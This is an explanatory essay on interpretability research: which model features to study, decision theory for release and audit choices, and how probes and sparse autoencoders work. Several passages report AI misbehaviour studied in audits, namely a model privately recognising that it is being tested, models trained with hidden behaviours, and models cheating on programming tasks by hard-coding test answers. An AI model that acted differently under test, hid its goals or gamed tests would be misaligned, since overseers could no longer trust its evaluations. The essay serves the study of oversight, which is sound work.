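# Which Features Interpretability Should Study: Those That Change a Model's Decisions or Everything It Represents

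## What a model represents and what it acts on

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what information neural networks contain while they run and how that information leads to their output. Developers design the training process, but the network learns its internal mechanisms during training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases the developers do not understand these mechanisms.

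A model that reads a customer's email may represent the language, the writer's mood and likely occupation, the grammatical role of each word, and much else. Very little of this affects whether the model recommends a refund. Researchers can look for the part that does, or try to describe everything the model represents, and they disagree about how much effort each approach deserves.

### From activations to an action

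A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes how each layer makes two additions to the list from the previous layer. One brings in information from earlier tokens (attention), and a small network computes the other from the list itself. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. It has 768 entries in the image model that Huang and Chang (2025) studied in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, and several thousand in a large language model.

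After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation at the last token by a fixed matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To turn the logits into probabilities, it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results. If the only possible answers are Yes and No, their probabilities depend only on z, the logit of Yes minus the logit of No. The probability of Yes is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is one half when z is 0 and about 73% when z is 1. A program that always takes the most likely token outputs Yes whenever z is above 0, while one that draws tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, still outputs No about 27% of the time when z is 1.

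An action is what a model does through its output, such as answering a question, refusing a request or sending an email. An email takes many tokens, so a researcher studying the choice to send one has to find the token at which the model makes that choice or grade the whole response. One-word answers are easier to study, which is partly why Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) chose a true-or-false task in *Decodability is Not Causality*.

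A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that a direction in the activations represents. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the direction (1, 1) stands for "the text is French" while (1, −1) stands for "the text is a question". The activation (5, 1) is then 3 × (1, 1) + 2 × (1, −1), so the French feature has the value 3 and the question feature the value 2. Neither the 5 nor the 1 means anything by itself, which is why researchers look for directions instead of reading single entries. Two numbers can represent only two features without interference. Large networks seem to represent far more features than they have numbers, which works as long as few features are active at once. Researchers call this the superposition hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues add that some representations do not fit the model of one concept per direction.

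### Decodable, decision-relevant, dormant

A feature is decodable if an outside tool can recover it from the activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations with known labels. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials on which a language model had given the wrong answer, and trained a probe on the last layer to predict the right one. In one condition the probe was correct 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

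A feature is decision-relevant if changing it within its normal range changes the action the model chooses in at least one of the contexts under consideration. Let A(x, f = v) be the action the model chooses in context x when feature f has the value v. Then f is decision-relevant for a set of contexts C if A(x, f = u) ≠ A(x, f = v) for some x in C and some values u and v in the normal range of f. Because a single context is enough to meet this definition, experimenters often report the share of contexts in which the action changes.

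A feature is dormant if the model represents it and it doesn't affect the model's choices in the contexts researchers have tested, but could in other contexts or after more training. The last condition concerns effects nobody has observed yet, so dormancy is harder to establish than decodability.

### A model small enough to check by hand

Imagine a bank's screening program that decides whether to stop a payment for review. It represents four features, each of them 0 or 1. Feature a is 1 if the amount is unusually large, b if the payment falls on a weekend, c if the payee is new, and t if the bank has declared a fraud alert. The program computes

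z = 2a + 0.1b + 3ct − 1

and stops the payment when z is above 0. A probe reads all four features without error, so decodability gives no reason to study one of them before another.

On a day without an alert, t is 0, so the term 3ct vanishes and z is 2a + 0.1b − 1. An ordinary payment scores −1 on a weekday and −0.9 on a weekend, and a large one scores 1 or 1.1. Only the amount determines the decision. A weekend adds 0.1 to the score, which is too little to change its sign, and a new payee does not affect the score.

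During an alert, z becomes 2a + 0.1b + 3c − 1. A new payee then raises the score of an ordinary weekday payment from −1 to 2, so the program stops it. If the amount is large, the new payee raises the score from 1 to 4, but the program would have stopped the payment anyway. So c changes the action only when a is 0. Feature a also loses some influence, because during an alert the program stops every payment to a new payee, whatever the amount.

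| Feature | Probe accuracy | Change in z, no alert (t = 0) | Flips the action, no alert | Change in z, alert (t = 1) | Flips the action, alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (large amount) | 100% | +2 | always | +2 | only if c = 0 |
| b (weekend) | 100% | +0.1 | never | +0.1 | never |
| c (new payee) | 100% | 0 | never | +3 | only if a = 0 |

Suppose a researcher tests this program only on days without an alert. Features b and c tie at zero if she counts flips, and b ranks higher if she measures the score, because b moves z a little and c does not move it. Both measures miss that c can stop a payment on its own under conditions the test left out, while b cannot do so under any conditions. More data from days without alerts would not help, and random data might not either. If alerts cover one payment in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 payments contains no alert about nine times in ten. The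 trigger t is just as easy to overlook. Changing either t or c does nothing while the other is 0, so a researcher who starts with every feature at 0 and varies one at a time finds neither.

Feature c is the clearest example of a dormant feature. Feature b could count as one only because more training might increase its effect. Training would have to raise its weight from 0.1 to above 1 before a weekend alone could stop an ordinary payment.

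### Contexts, ranges and measures

A claim that a feature "matters" is incomplete unless it specifies a set of contexts, a range over which the feature may change, and a measure of the output. Published experiments show that changing any one of these can reverse the conclusion.

*Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), an informal research note from the AI company Anthropic, describes a feature whose effect depended on context. When the researchers asked a model for the color of grass, two features that both seemed to represent green were active, with similar top examples and associated words. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red". Suppressing the other did not change the answer, but when the researchers asked for the hex value of green, the code that web pages use for colors, suppressing it changed 00FF00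 (green) to 0000FF (blue). A study that tested only the grass question would have classified this feature as unused. Effects can also change direction between contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which adding a feature's direction sometimes pushed the output the opposite way from the one intended.

Whether a feature like b counts as affecting the output depends on how the output is measured. Tiwari and colleagues told Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct model to answer factual statements falsely. They subtracted the logit of "False" from the logit of "True" and counted a flip whenever the sign of the difference changed, the same rule the screening program uses. Under this rule, a feature that shifts the difference without changing its sign scores zero. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech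 Language Models* (2026) found that information about a speaker's emotion behaves much like b. This information reached the final logits, but swapping it for the corresponding information from another recording never raised the rate of changed answers by more than about two percentage points over a random control. Swapping the part of the activation that lines up with the model's output directions raised the rate by as much as 36 points.

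Whether such a small shift matters depends on how the screening program turns scores into actions. If the program drew its decisions at random from the probabilities, a weekend would raise the chance of stopping an ordinary payment from 26.9% to 28.9%. The program would then stop about twenty more of every thousand ordinary payments on weekends, even though the weekend feature never flips the action under the stricter rule.

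Range matters because an experimenter can set an activation to values that no input would produce. If b is set to 11, z is 0.1 for an ordinary payment and the program stops it, but b is never above 1 for a real payment. The result would show what a researcher can force the program to do, and very little about how it treats real payments. Tiwari and colleagues guarded against this mistake by checking that their most effective ablation removed only 5.7% of the activation's size on average, and that the model still answered True or False every time.

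Each feature in the screening program exists in one place, but real networks copy and rework information from layer to layer. The layers where a probe can read information can therefore differ from those where changing it affects the output. Huang and Chang trained an image model to count objects and then moved activations between images. In the middle layers, moving one object's activation could change the model's count, although a probe recovered the count from that activation only poorly. In the last layers, a probe recovered the count from the same position with over 90% accuracy, but moving the activation had no effect. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) reports that a probe could read a conversation partner's level of expertise from a language model's early layers, but that changing this information altered the output only past the middle of the network.

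A null result may therefore apply only to the place where the researcher intervened. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small networks to close nested brackets in the right order. They could decode the number of open brackets, the distance back to the matching one, and the identity of the most recent open bracket. Blocking the network's attention to the most recent open bracket cut its accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points on the harder versions of the task. Removing the directions for the number of open brackets did not reduce accuracy, but further interventions inside the attention step indicated that the network uses those directions to determine where to attend.

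### The model's decision and the overseer's decision

All of this concerns the model's choice, but the people responsible for the model also choose whether to release it, retrain it, or investigate it further. A feature can bear on the model's choice without bearing on theirs, or vice versa.

The green feature that turned "Green" into "Red" determines the model's answer about grass, but no overseer would release or hold back a model because of it.

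The reverse case comes up in safety testing. During an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used a tool that translates activations into English. They found cases where the model represented the situation as a test without saying so in its output. Suppose researchers remove the feature in one such case and the model behaves exactly as well as before. The feature is then not decision-relevant in that test, but the overseers have still learned that the model can tell the test from ordinary use. If they have run forty other tests in the same style without checking any of them this way, they could reasonably delay the release until they have.

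Dormant features often belong here as well. If the bank's managers learn in a quiet month that the program will stop every payment to a new payee once an alert begins, they can change the program before customers complain, even though the feature has not yet affected any payment. The value of this information depends on the options the managers have, which a list of flipped actions does not include.

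### Why a feature that matters still needs a description

Description and relevance are compatible under these definitions. Sharkey and colleagues say that an account of a network component can explain what makes it active, what happens after it becomes active, or preferably both. Either explanation is weak on its own. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scored features separately on how well they track the input and how well they predict the effect on the output. It found that features with high input scores were relatively poor tools for changing what a model writes, even when they looked relevant to the concept, so a label based only on inputs can mislead. Conversely, the bank's managers can't act on a report that "feature 8,112 stops payments" until somebody works out that the feature stands for new payees.

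A description can be useful even if it doesn't separate what a model represents from what it acts on. Sharkey and colleagues observe that a method may help catch the mechanisms that cause deception even if it can't distinguish them from features that only recognize it, because it flags both. The disagreement is about how much of what a model represents to describe, and whether to do so before or after finding out which features affect its decisions.

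Researchers have limited time and millions of features to study. Sharkey and colleagues cite a dictionary of 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4 that still failed to capture much of what the model uses to predict text. Two leading teams have already moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain Google DeepMind's shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and Lindsey (2026) reports Anthropic's in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

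## Stating the decision and working out what information is worth

A team that has given up on explaining a whole network must still choose which findings are worth the work of getting them. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to calculate a finding's value. For a given choice, that value is how much better somebody would choose with the finding than without it.

### The parts of a decision problem

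To turn a question like "does this model have a hidden flaw?" into a decision problem, a researcher specifies five things. The states are the mutually exclusive ways the world might be, such as the model being flawed or sound. The actions are what the overseer can do, such as releasing the model or holding it back. The utility is the value of each action in each state, and the prior is the probability of each state before any test. The signal is whatever the overseer observes before choosing, such as a probe's reading, a list of active features or a transcript. To use the signal, the overseer also needs to know how often each possible observation occurs in each state.

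All the actions here are the overseer's. The model's own choices appear only in the other parts. "Flawed" may mean that the model would do something harmful in some context, and the signal may include what the model did in a test.

In the 2026 essay *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Jessica Hullman describes an auditor trying to detect toxic training data. How hard this is depends on what the auditor sees, how common toxic training is, and how the researcher scores the answers. Hullman adds that user studies often give participants one scoring rule, or none, and then grade them under another. If participants flag every doubtful model because they think a miss is worse than a false alarm, but the researcher only counts correct answers, their scores reflect their misunderstanding of the scoring as well as the quality of the tool.

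### The value of a signal

Let s be the state, a the action, u(a, s) the utility and v the reading of the signal. Then

value of information = E_v[ max_a E(u(a, s) | v) ] − max_a E(u(a, s))

The second term is the expected utility of the best single action without the signal. For the first term, the overseer updates her probabilities by Bayes' rule after each possible reading and picks the best action for that reading. She then averages the expected utilities of these actions over all readings, weighted by how likely each reading is. The difference is never negative for someone who follows these steps, since she can always ignore the signal. It is zero if the same action is best after every reading. Davies and Sankar (2025), in *The value of conceptual knowledge*, credit the idea to Ronald Howard (1966) and to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer (1961).

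### A release decision

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw. Releasing a sound model is worth +10, releasing a flawed one is worth −100, and holding the model back is worth 0. Releasing it without a test has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so holding it back is better. Release is better only when the probability p of a flaw satisfies 10(1 − p) > 100p, or p < 1/11 (about 9.1%).

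A perfect test would let the overseer release every sound model and hold back every flawed one. That is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, the most any test can be worth here.

A test might have 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of flawed models, and 90% specificity, meaning it clears 90% of sound ones. Out of 100 models, it clears 81 sound ones and 1 flawed one, so a cleared model has a 1.2% chance of being flawed, and the overseer releases it. The test flags 9 sound models and 9 flawed ones, and she holds back all 18. The test is worth (81 × 10 − 1 × 100)/100 = 7.1 per model.

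A weaker test has 40% sensitivity and 65% specificity. Out of 1,000 models, it clears 585 sound ones and 60 flawed ones, so a cleared model has a 9.3% chance of being flawed. It flags 315 sound ones and 40 flawed ones, so a flagged model has an 11.3% chance. Both figures are above the 9.1% threshold, so the overseer holds the model back whatever the result. The test therefore has no value to her, even though it is informative and moves her probability in the right direction.

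Small changes to the numbers would alter this result. The weaker test would be worth 0.05 if either its sensitivity were 42% or the loss from releasing a flawed model were 80 instead of 100. In the second case, the overseer would release by default and hold a model back only if its probability of being flawed were above 11.1%. A flagged model would be just above that threshold.

Or suppose she runs a second test with the same error rates as the weaker one, and the two make their mistakes independently. A model that passes both has an 8.6% chance of a flaw, so she releases it, and the pair is worth 0.20 although each test alone is worth 0. Similarly, a researcher who drops every feature description that would not change the decision by itself can lose a set that would have changed it together. This is a reason to describe somewhat more features than valuing them one at a time would justify,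 but only a weak reason to describe everything, since one good test is worth 35 times as much as this pair.

### Comparing tests without naming the decision

A researcher who builds a tool for unknown users might prefer a ranking that does not depend on those users' stakes. David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) gave a way to compare experiments without knowing those stakes. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines one signal as more informative than another in Blackwell's order if it is more useful for all decision problems. By Blackwell's theorem, this holds exactly when someone could produce the weaker signal by adding noise to the stronger one, without looking at the state again. Economists call this garbling.

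This relation holds between the two tests above. If an overseer runs the better test, then randomly flags 40.6% of the models it flagged and 34.4% of those it cleared, the result has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 65%, the same as the weaker test. So no overseer has a reason to prefer the weaker test at the same price, whatever her prior and stakes.

Many pairs of tests have no such relation. Suppose test A has 99% sensitivity and 50% specificity, and test B has 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In the release decision, A is worth 4.4 and B is worth 4.9. If the loss from releasing a flawed model is 1,000 instead of 100, A is worth 3.5 and B is worth nothing, because B misses too many flaws. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that with two states, the comparison can rest entirely on the two kinds of error, misses and false alarms. A benchmark that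 ranks interpretability tools by a single score therefore weights misses against false alarms, whether or not its designers chose the weights.

### Three values of an explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply this machinery to explanations of AI models. In their set-up a model takes an input x and gives an output ŷ, and a tool computes an explanation z from the two. They imagine an ideal reasoner who knows the true joint distribution of signals and states and always picks the best action. Let R(·) be this reasoner's expected utility after seeing whatever stands in the brackets, h the decisions people make without the explanation, and B the utility people actually achieve. The three values are:

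- theoretic value = R(x) − R(nothing)
- human-complementary value = R(x) − R(h)
- behavioural value = B(with the explanation) − B(without it)

The theoretic value is the most that an ideal reasoner could gain from looking at individual cases instead of going by the average. It does not depend on the explanation, so a researcher can estimate it before building one. For a biopsy decision based on hospital records and chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues estimated it at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what the reasoner would score without seeing any patient.

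The human-complementary value subtracts what people already know. R(h) counts all the information in their decisions, even if they misuse it. For example, an auditor who was wrong every time would have a perfect R(h), since the reasoner could reverse each answer.

The behavioural value comes from an experiment that assigns explanations at random, and it can be negative. It can also exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than they would by always choosing the action that is best on average.

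When Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier studies, these quantities helped to account for the results. In the first study, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Their unaided decisions carried little information, which left a lot of room for help, and heatmaps of influential words raised their accuracy by 0.10. Heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 0.07, and the confidence intervals overlap. Much of the gain may therefore have had nothing to do with which words were highlighted. In the second study, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no information beyond what was already in people's own decisions, and the measured effects lay between −0.02 and 0.01. Researchers could have predicted this by estimating the human-complementary value before running the study.

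### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

The central proof in the same work is short. Compare a reasoner who sees x and ŷ with one who sees x, ŷ and z. The second can discard z and be in the first one's position. The first can compute z, because z is a function of x and ŷ, and be in the second one's position. Each signal is thus a garbling of the other, and by Blackwell's theorem they have the same value in every decision problem:

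R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ)

The same argument shows that the model's output ŷ adds nothing either, because ŷ is a function of x if x includes everything the model sees. In the same way, someone who can instantly multiply any two numbers learns nothing from being shown their product or the working.

Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers an explanation assumes that its readers fall short of this ideal, and they describe two ways this can happen. A misinformed reader gets a noisy version of the information in x, and an explanation can make the relevant part easier to find. A misoptimizing reader has the right beliefs but chooses badly, and an explanation can help them judge when to follow the model's output.

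### An audit for toxic training data

Guo and colleagues also tried the framework on an interpretability tool. They trained one network on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test comment, they picked one of the networks at random and let it continue the text. The auditor then had to decide whether this network was the one trained on toxic comments, and the score was the share of correct answers. In five conditions, the auditor also saw the one to five most important features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature came with a short description.

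| Features shown | Measured gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

For an ideal reasoner, the value of the features levels off at three. Those three alone come within about 4% of the full theoretic value, so they contain almost everything the auditor needs. The measured gains are still tiny with three features but keep rising as more are added. This may be because the fourth and fifth features repeat information from the first three, which helps an auditor who missed it the first time.

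The auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B, which also wrote the feature descriptions. The experiment therefore measures how one fairly small model uses such features, and human auditors might do better or worse. The two prompts also differed in wording, and only the one with features described the model as a security analyst. This probably had little effect by itself, because the same wording with one feature produced no gain.

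A more serious problem is that neither prompt mentioned that there were two networks, how likely each was, or how the answers would be scored. According to Hullman's essay, researchers should tell participants the possible states, the prior and the scoring rule. These omissions could explain some of the gap between 0.04 and the ideal.

### Overseers who do not know the true distribution

Real overseers do not know the joint distribution of signals and states, but the proof does not require them to. Suppose an overseer is unsure which of several distributions is right and gives each a probability. If she knows how to compute z from x and ŷ, she could have predicted z with certainty, so seeing z cannot change any of her probabilities.

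The result seems to hold even for some overseers who cannot settle on one prior. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) shows that, for one class of problems, a more informative experiment is still more valuable to decision-makers who hold a set of priors and guard against the worst of them. Two signals that are garblings of each other should therefore be worth the same to these decision-makers too.

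The proof fails when z depends on something the overseer does not know. This is normal in an audit, because activations depend on the network's weights as well as on the input. In the toxic-comment audit, for example, the overseer does not know which of two networks ran. Suppose both continue a comment with the same harmless words, but a feature for insults is active in only one of them. On such comments, an ideal reasoner who saw only the input and output would identify the network with 50% accuracy. Checking whether the feature was active would raise that to 100%.

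Hullman writes that the information in a model's inputs and outputs limits what any explanation can provide. This is right when a doctor uses a fixed, known model to learn about a patient, but it doesn't apply to an overseer who wants to know what kind of model she has.

An overseer who holds a copy of the weights could in principle compute every activation herself, which would make z predictable again. She would need far more time than she has. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to the predictions an observer is able to make. Let V be the set of predictors available to her, and let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average surprise (negative log probability) that any of them achieves when predicting Y from X. The usable information in X about Y is then

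I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Processing can increase this quantity when computation is limited, but not when it is unlimited, because the quantity then equals ordinary mutual information. An encrypted message and its decryption contain the same information for somebody who can break the code, but everyone else can predict far more from the plain text. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes the related argument that computation can create information for observers with limited time. An interpretability tool applied to known weights works much like decryption, because it can make information already in the weights easier to use.

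More usable information can still lead to worse choices. For example, the weaker test from the release decision is worth nothing to a careful overseer. A clear result should lower her probability of a flaw from 10% to 9.3%. An overseer who overreacts and doubles the shift believes 8.6%, releases the model, and loses an average of 0.15 per model tested. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives a similar two-action example. It proves that, among rules that distort the correct probabilities in some fixed way or leave them unchanged, only Bayes' rule guarantees that more information never hurts and is sometimes useful. Underreaction is safer than overreaction because, although it can make an overseer worse off with more information than with less, it never makes her worse off with a signal than with none.

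Some overseers also lack the knowledge they need to react to an explanation. Guo and colleagues describe an uninformed agent who does not know how explanations relate to the state, and who gains nothing unless the explanation contains the answer. An auditor is in roughly this position if they learn that the insult feature is active but do not know how often it is active in networks with clean training data.

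### Information that auditors do not use

A larger set of audits shows the same gap between what a tool's output contains and what its user achieves. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% using the best tool, which generates varied openings for the model to continue and does not use the model's internals.

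Tools that read or change activations did less well. A tool that steered the models towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, a behavioural value of about −13 percentage points. The steered models admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed the false leads. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average, though they raised success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 on some models that had learned to argue against AI regulation. On models that cheated at programming tasks by hard-coding test answers, the autoencoder returned features about the problems' input and output formats. The agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

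Success rates alone cannot distinguish a tool that provides no useful information from one whose user fails to use that information. In audits of models with planted gender or race bias, *How to train your model organism* (2026) therefore uses separate scores, first for how much of the tool's raw output is relevant to the bias and then for how well the auditing agent does with it.

A description might also help later by suggesting a better test. Davies and Sankar analyze the case of a farmer who has two fertilizers but only one trial. If he knows that both work mainly by supplying nitrogen, he can use them together and learn about both at once. Suppose the two effects have a correlation of 0.8, and the noise in the trial has the same variance as each effect. By their formulas, the best trial then removes 58% of his uncertainty, measured as variance, compared with 25% for a farmer who treats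 the effects as unrelated. The advantage disappears when data are unlimited. By analogy, knowing how a network's features relate to one another should help most when tests are few and expensive, which is a better argument for broad description than curiosity alone.

There is little evidence so far that interpretability tools deliver this benefit. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) re-examined four published cases in which a tool that translates activations into English, built by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, had revealed the cause of a model's behaviour. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour, without the tool.

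### What each purpose requires

The value of a finding depends on what the overseer can do with it, and overseers want different things from interpretability. The last column of the table below uses the bank's screening program again as an example. Its score includes the term 3ct for a new payee (c) during a fraud alert (t).

| Purpose | The overseer's choice | Evidence needed | In the screening program |
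|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Whether to step in now | A prediction of what the model will do | The score, read before the program acts |
| Incident investigation | How to respond to one bad outcome | The cause in that case | Whether this payment would have gone through to a known payee |
| Repair | Which change to make | A lever that changes the behaviour | The weight of 3 on new payees during an alert |
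| Forecast | Whether to rely on the model in new conditions | Knowledge of dormant features | That a new payee can stop a payment once an alert begins |

A monitor can use any feature that predicts trouble, including one the model ignores. The probe in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* often recovered the right answer when the model had given a wrong one. A monitor that compared the two answers might catch some of the errors, though the probe does not explain them. But a correlation that holds today may not hold in new conditions.

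An investigation needs evidence of causes as well as correlations. Karvonen and colleagues describe a case in which Gemma-3-27B misread a short program and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30, so the original names had caused the misreading. They collected many such experiments and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict, from the transcript, whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Access to any of three tools that read activations did not improve its predictions. The tools' outputs almost always described both the concept and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. One tool's output explicitly gave the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

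An overseer who can rerun the model does not need a tool for this. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a complete investigation by prompt edits at one or two dollars, and a tool is worth only what it adds to those edits. The negative result matters more for questions that no edit can settle cleanly, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested drove a model's behaviour. The overseer cannot check a tool's answer to such a question directly, and the tools' results on questions that can be checked give little reason to trust them.

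Finding a cause of a decision does not always provide a way to change it. If the program stops a large payment to a new payee during an alert, changing either fact alone leaves the payment stopped. Changes can also have side effects. Lowering the weight of 3 to 0.5 would let ordinary payments to new payees through during an alert, including fraudulent ones. To evaluate a tool for repairs, Hullman suggests treating the outcome of the repair as the unknown state, for example whether a change based on the tool's findings reduces toxic output on new inputs. A tool that finds causes but no usable way to act on them would then rightly score poorly.

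A ranking of features by their present effect helps least with forecasts. On days without an alert, a program with the term 3ct and a program without it make the same decisions and produce the same ranking. Seeing the ranking doesn't change an overseer's probabilities for which of the two programs she has, so it is worth nothing for that choice.

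## Listing what the model represents

To forecast a model's behaviour, an overseer needs a list of what the model represents, including features that have no effect yet. Researchers who know which property to look for train a probe for it. Otherwise, they use a tool that breaks activations into parts, and then work out what each part stands for.

### Training a probe

Suppose the bank replaces its screening program with a neural network, and a researcher wants to know whether the network represents new payees. She runs several thousand past payments through it and saves the activation h at one layer for each. From the bank's records, she labels each payment 1 if the payee was new and 0 if not. She sets a fifth of the payments aside and fits a linear probe to the rest:

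P(new payee) = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here w contains one weight for each number in the activation, w·h is the weighted sum of those numbers, and b is a constant. The researcher fits the probe by adjusting w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. She then checks the probe on the payments she set aside.

This test can mislead her. If the same customers appear in both groups, the probe may score well by recognizing customers. If 95% of payments go to known payees, a probe that always outputs "known" is right 95% of the time. Many researchers therefore report the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one (0.5 for guessing).

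### Controls for a probe that learns the task itself

A more serious worry is that the probe computes the labels itself. Given enough capacity and data, it can learn to produce the right labels from activations that contain only the information needed to compute them. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied this problem using probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and used that label wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be an adverb. A probe can get these labels right only by identifying the word and memorizing its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

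| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task but far better at memorizing arbitrary labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were 0.6 points more accurate than probes on its second but 5.4 points less selective, perhaps because individual words are easier to identify in the first layer.

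*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task looks nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is memorization. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring the length of the shortest message that could convey the labels to somebody who already has the activations. This length reflects the effort of extracting the property as well as the final accuracy.

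Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcut they suspect a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an activation patch taken from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, so that only position helps predict the label. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another.

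### What a high score shows

A high score with good selectivity shows that a probe of that kind can recover the property from the activations, on data like the test data. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade claims about features on a six-level scale and place those based on a successful probe near the bottom. Claims near the top require measurements showing that intervening on the feature changes the model's behaviour. Results from probes and interventions often conflict.

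The probe may also be detecting a different property that correlates with the one it is named for. If half of the bank's payments went to new payees, and 90% of those payments but only 10% of the others were unusually large, a probe could detect new payees with 90% accuracy in a network that represents only the amount. The probe would be just as accurate on the payments the researcher set aside, because they contain the same correlation. If she retested it on payments where the amount was unrelated to whether the payee was new, its accuracy would fall to 50%.

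A low score does not prove the information is missing. Shi and colleagues give an example in which a single number stores two features. If each feature is rarely active, a simple nonlinear decoder recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

### Reversing the direction

Probe scores are also hard to compare between properties. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained probes on wav2vec2-base, a model that learns from recorded speech. At the best layer for each property, the probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, averaged over classes. The probes had to distinguish hundreds of speakers but far fewer sounds, so we can't tell from these scores which property accounts for more of the activation.

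Shen and colleagues built an encoding probe, which predicts the activation from a list of known properties: speech sounds, speaker identity, grammar, word meaning, and acoustic measurements such as pitch. They measured the share of the activation's variance that the prediction left unexplained. Then they removed one group of properties, fitted the probe again, and recorded how much that share rose. The rise is the share that only the removed group explains.

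In the original model and in a version retrained to transcribe speech, speech sounds explained more of the variance than speaker identity did, although the speaker was easier to decode from the original model. A third version, retrained to identify speakers, showed the opposite in its upper layers. Removing speaker identity left almost all of the variance unexplained, while removing speech sounds changed hardly anything. An ordinary probe could still recover speech sounds from those layers well above the baseline.

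These contributions depend partly on how the researcher describes each property. When Shen and colleagues compressed their description of word meaning from 100 numbers to 25, its measured contribution fell to 57% of the original. They therefore trust comparisons of one property across models more than rankings of different properties. The encoding probe also cannot show what a network uses, because a property can account for little of an activation and still determine the output.

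### Sparse autoencoders

Both kinds of probe need a list of properties in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns its own list. Its encoder turns an activation a into a long list of feature strengths c, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a learned direction and adds the results to get a reconstruction â. The standard training method minimizes

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ cᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some newer versions, called TopK autoencoders, have no penalty and instead keep only the k strongest features. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is strongest.

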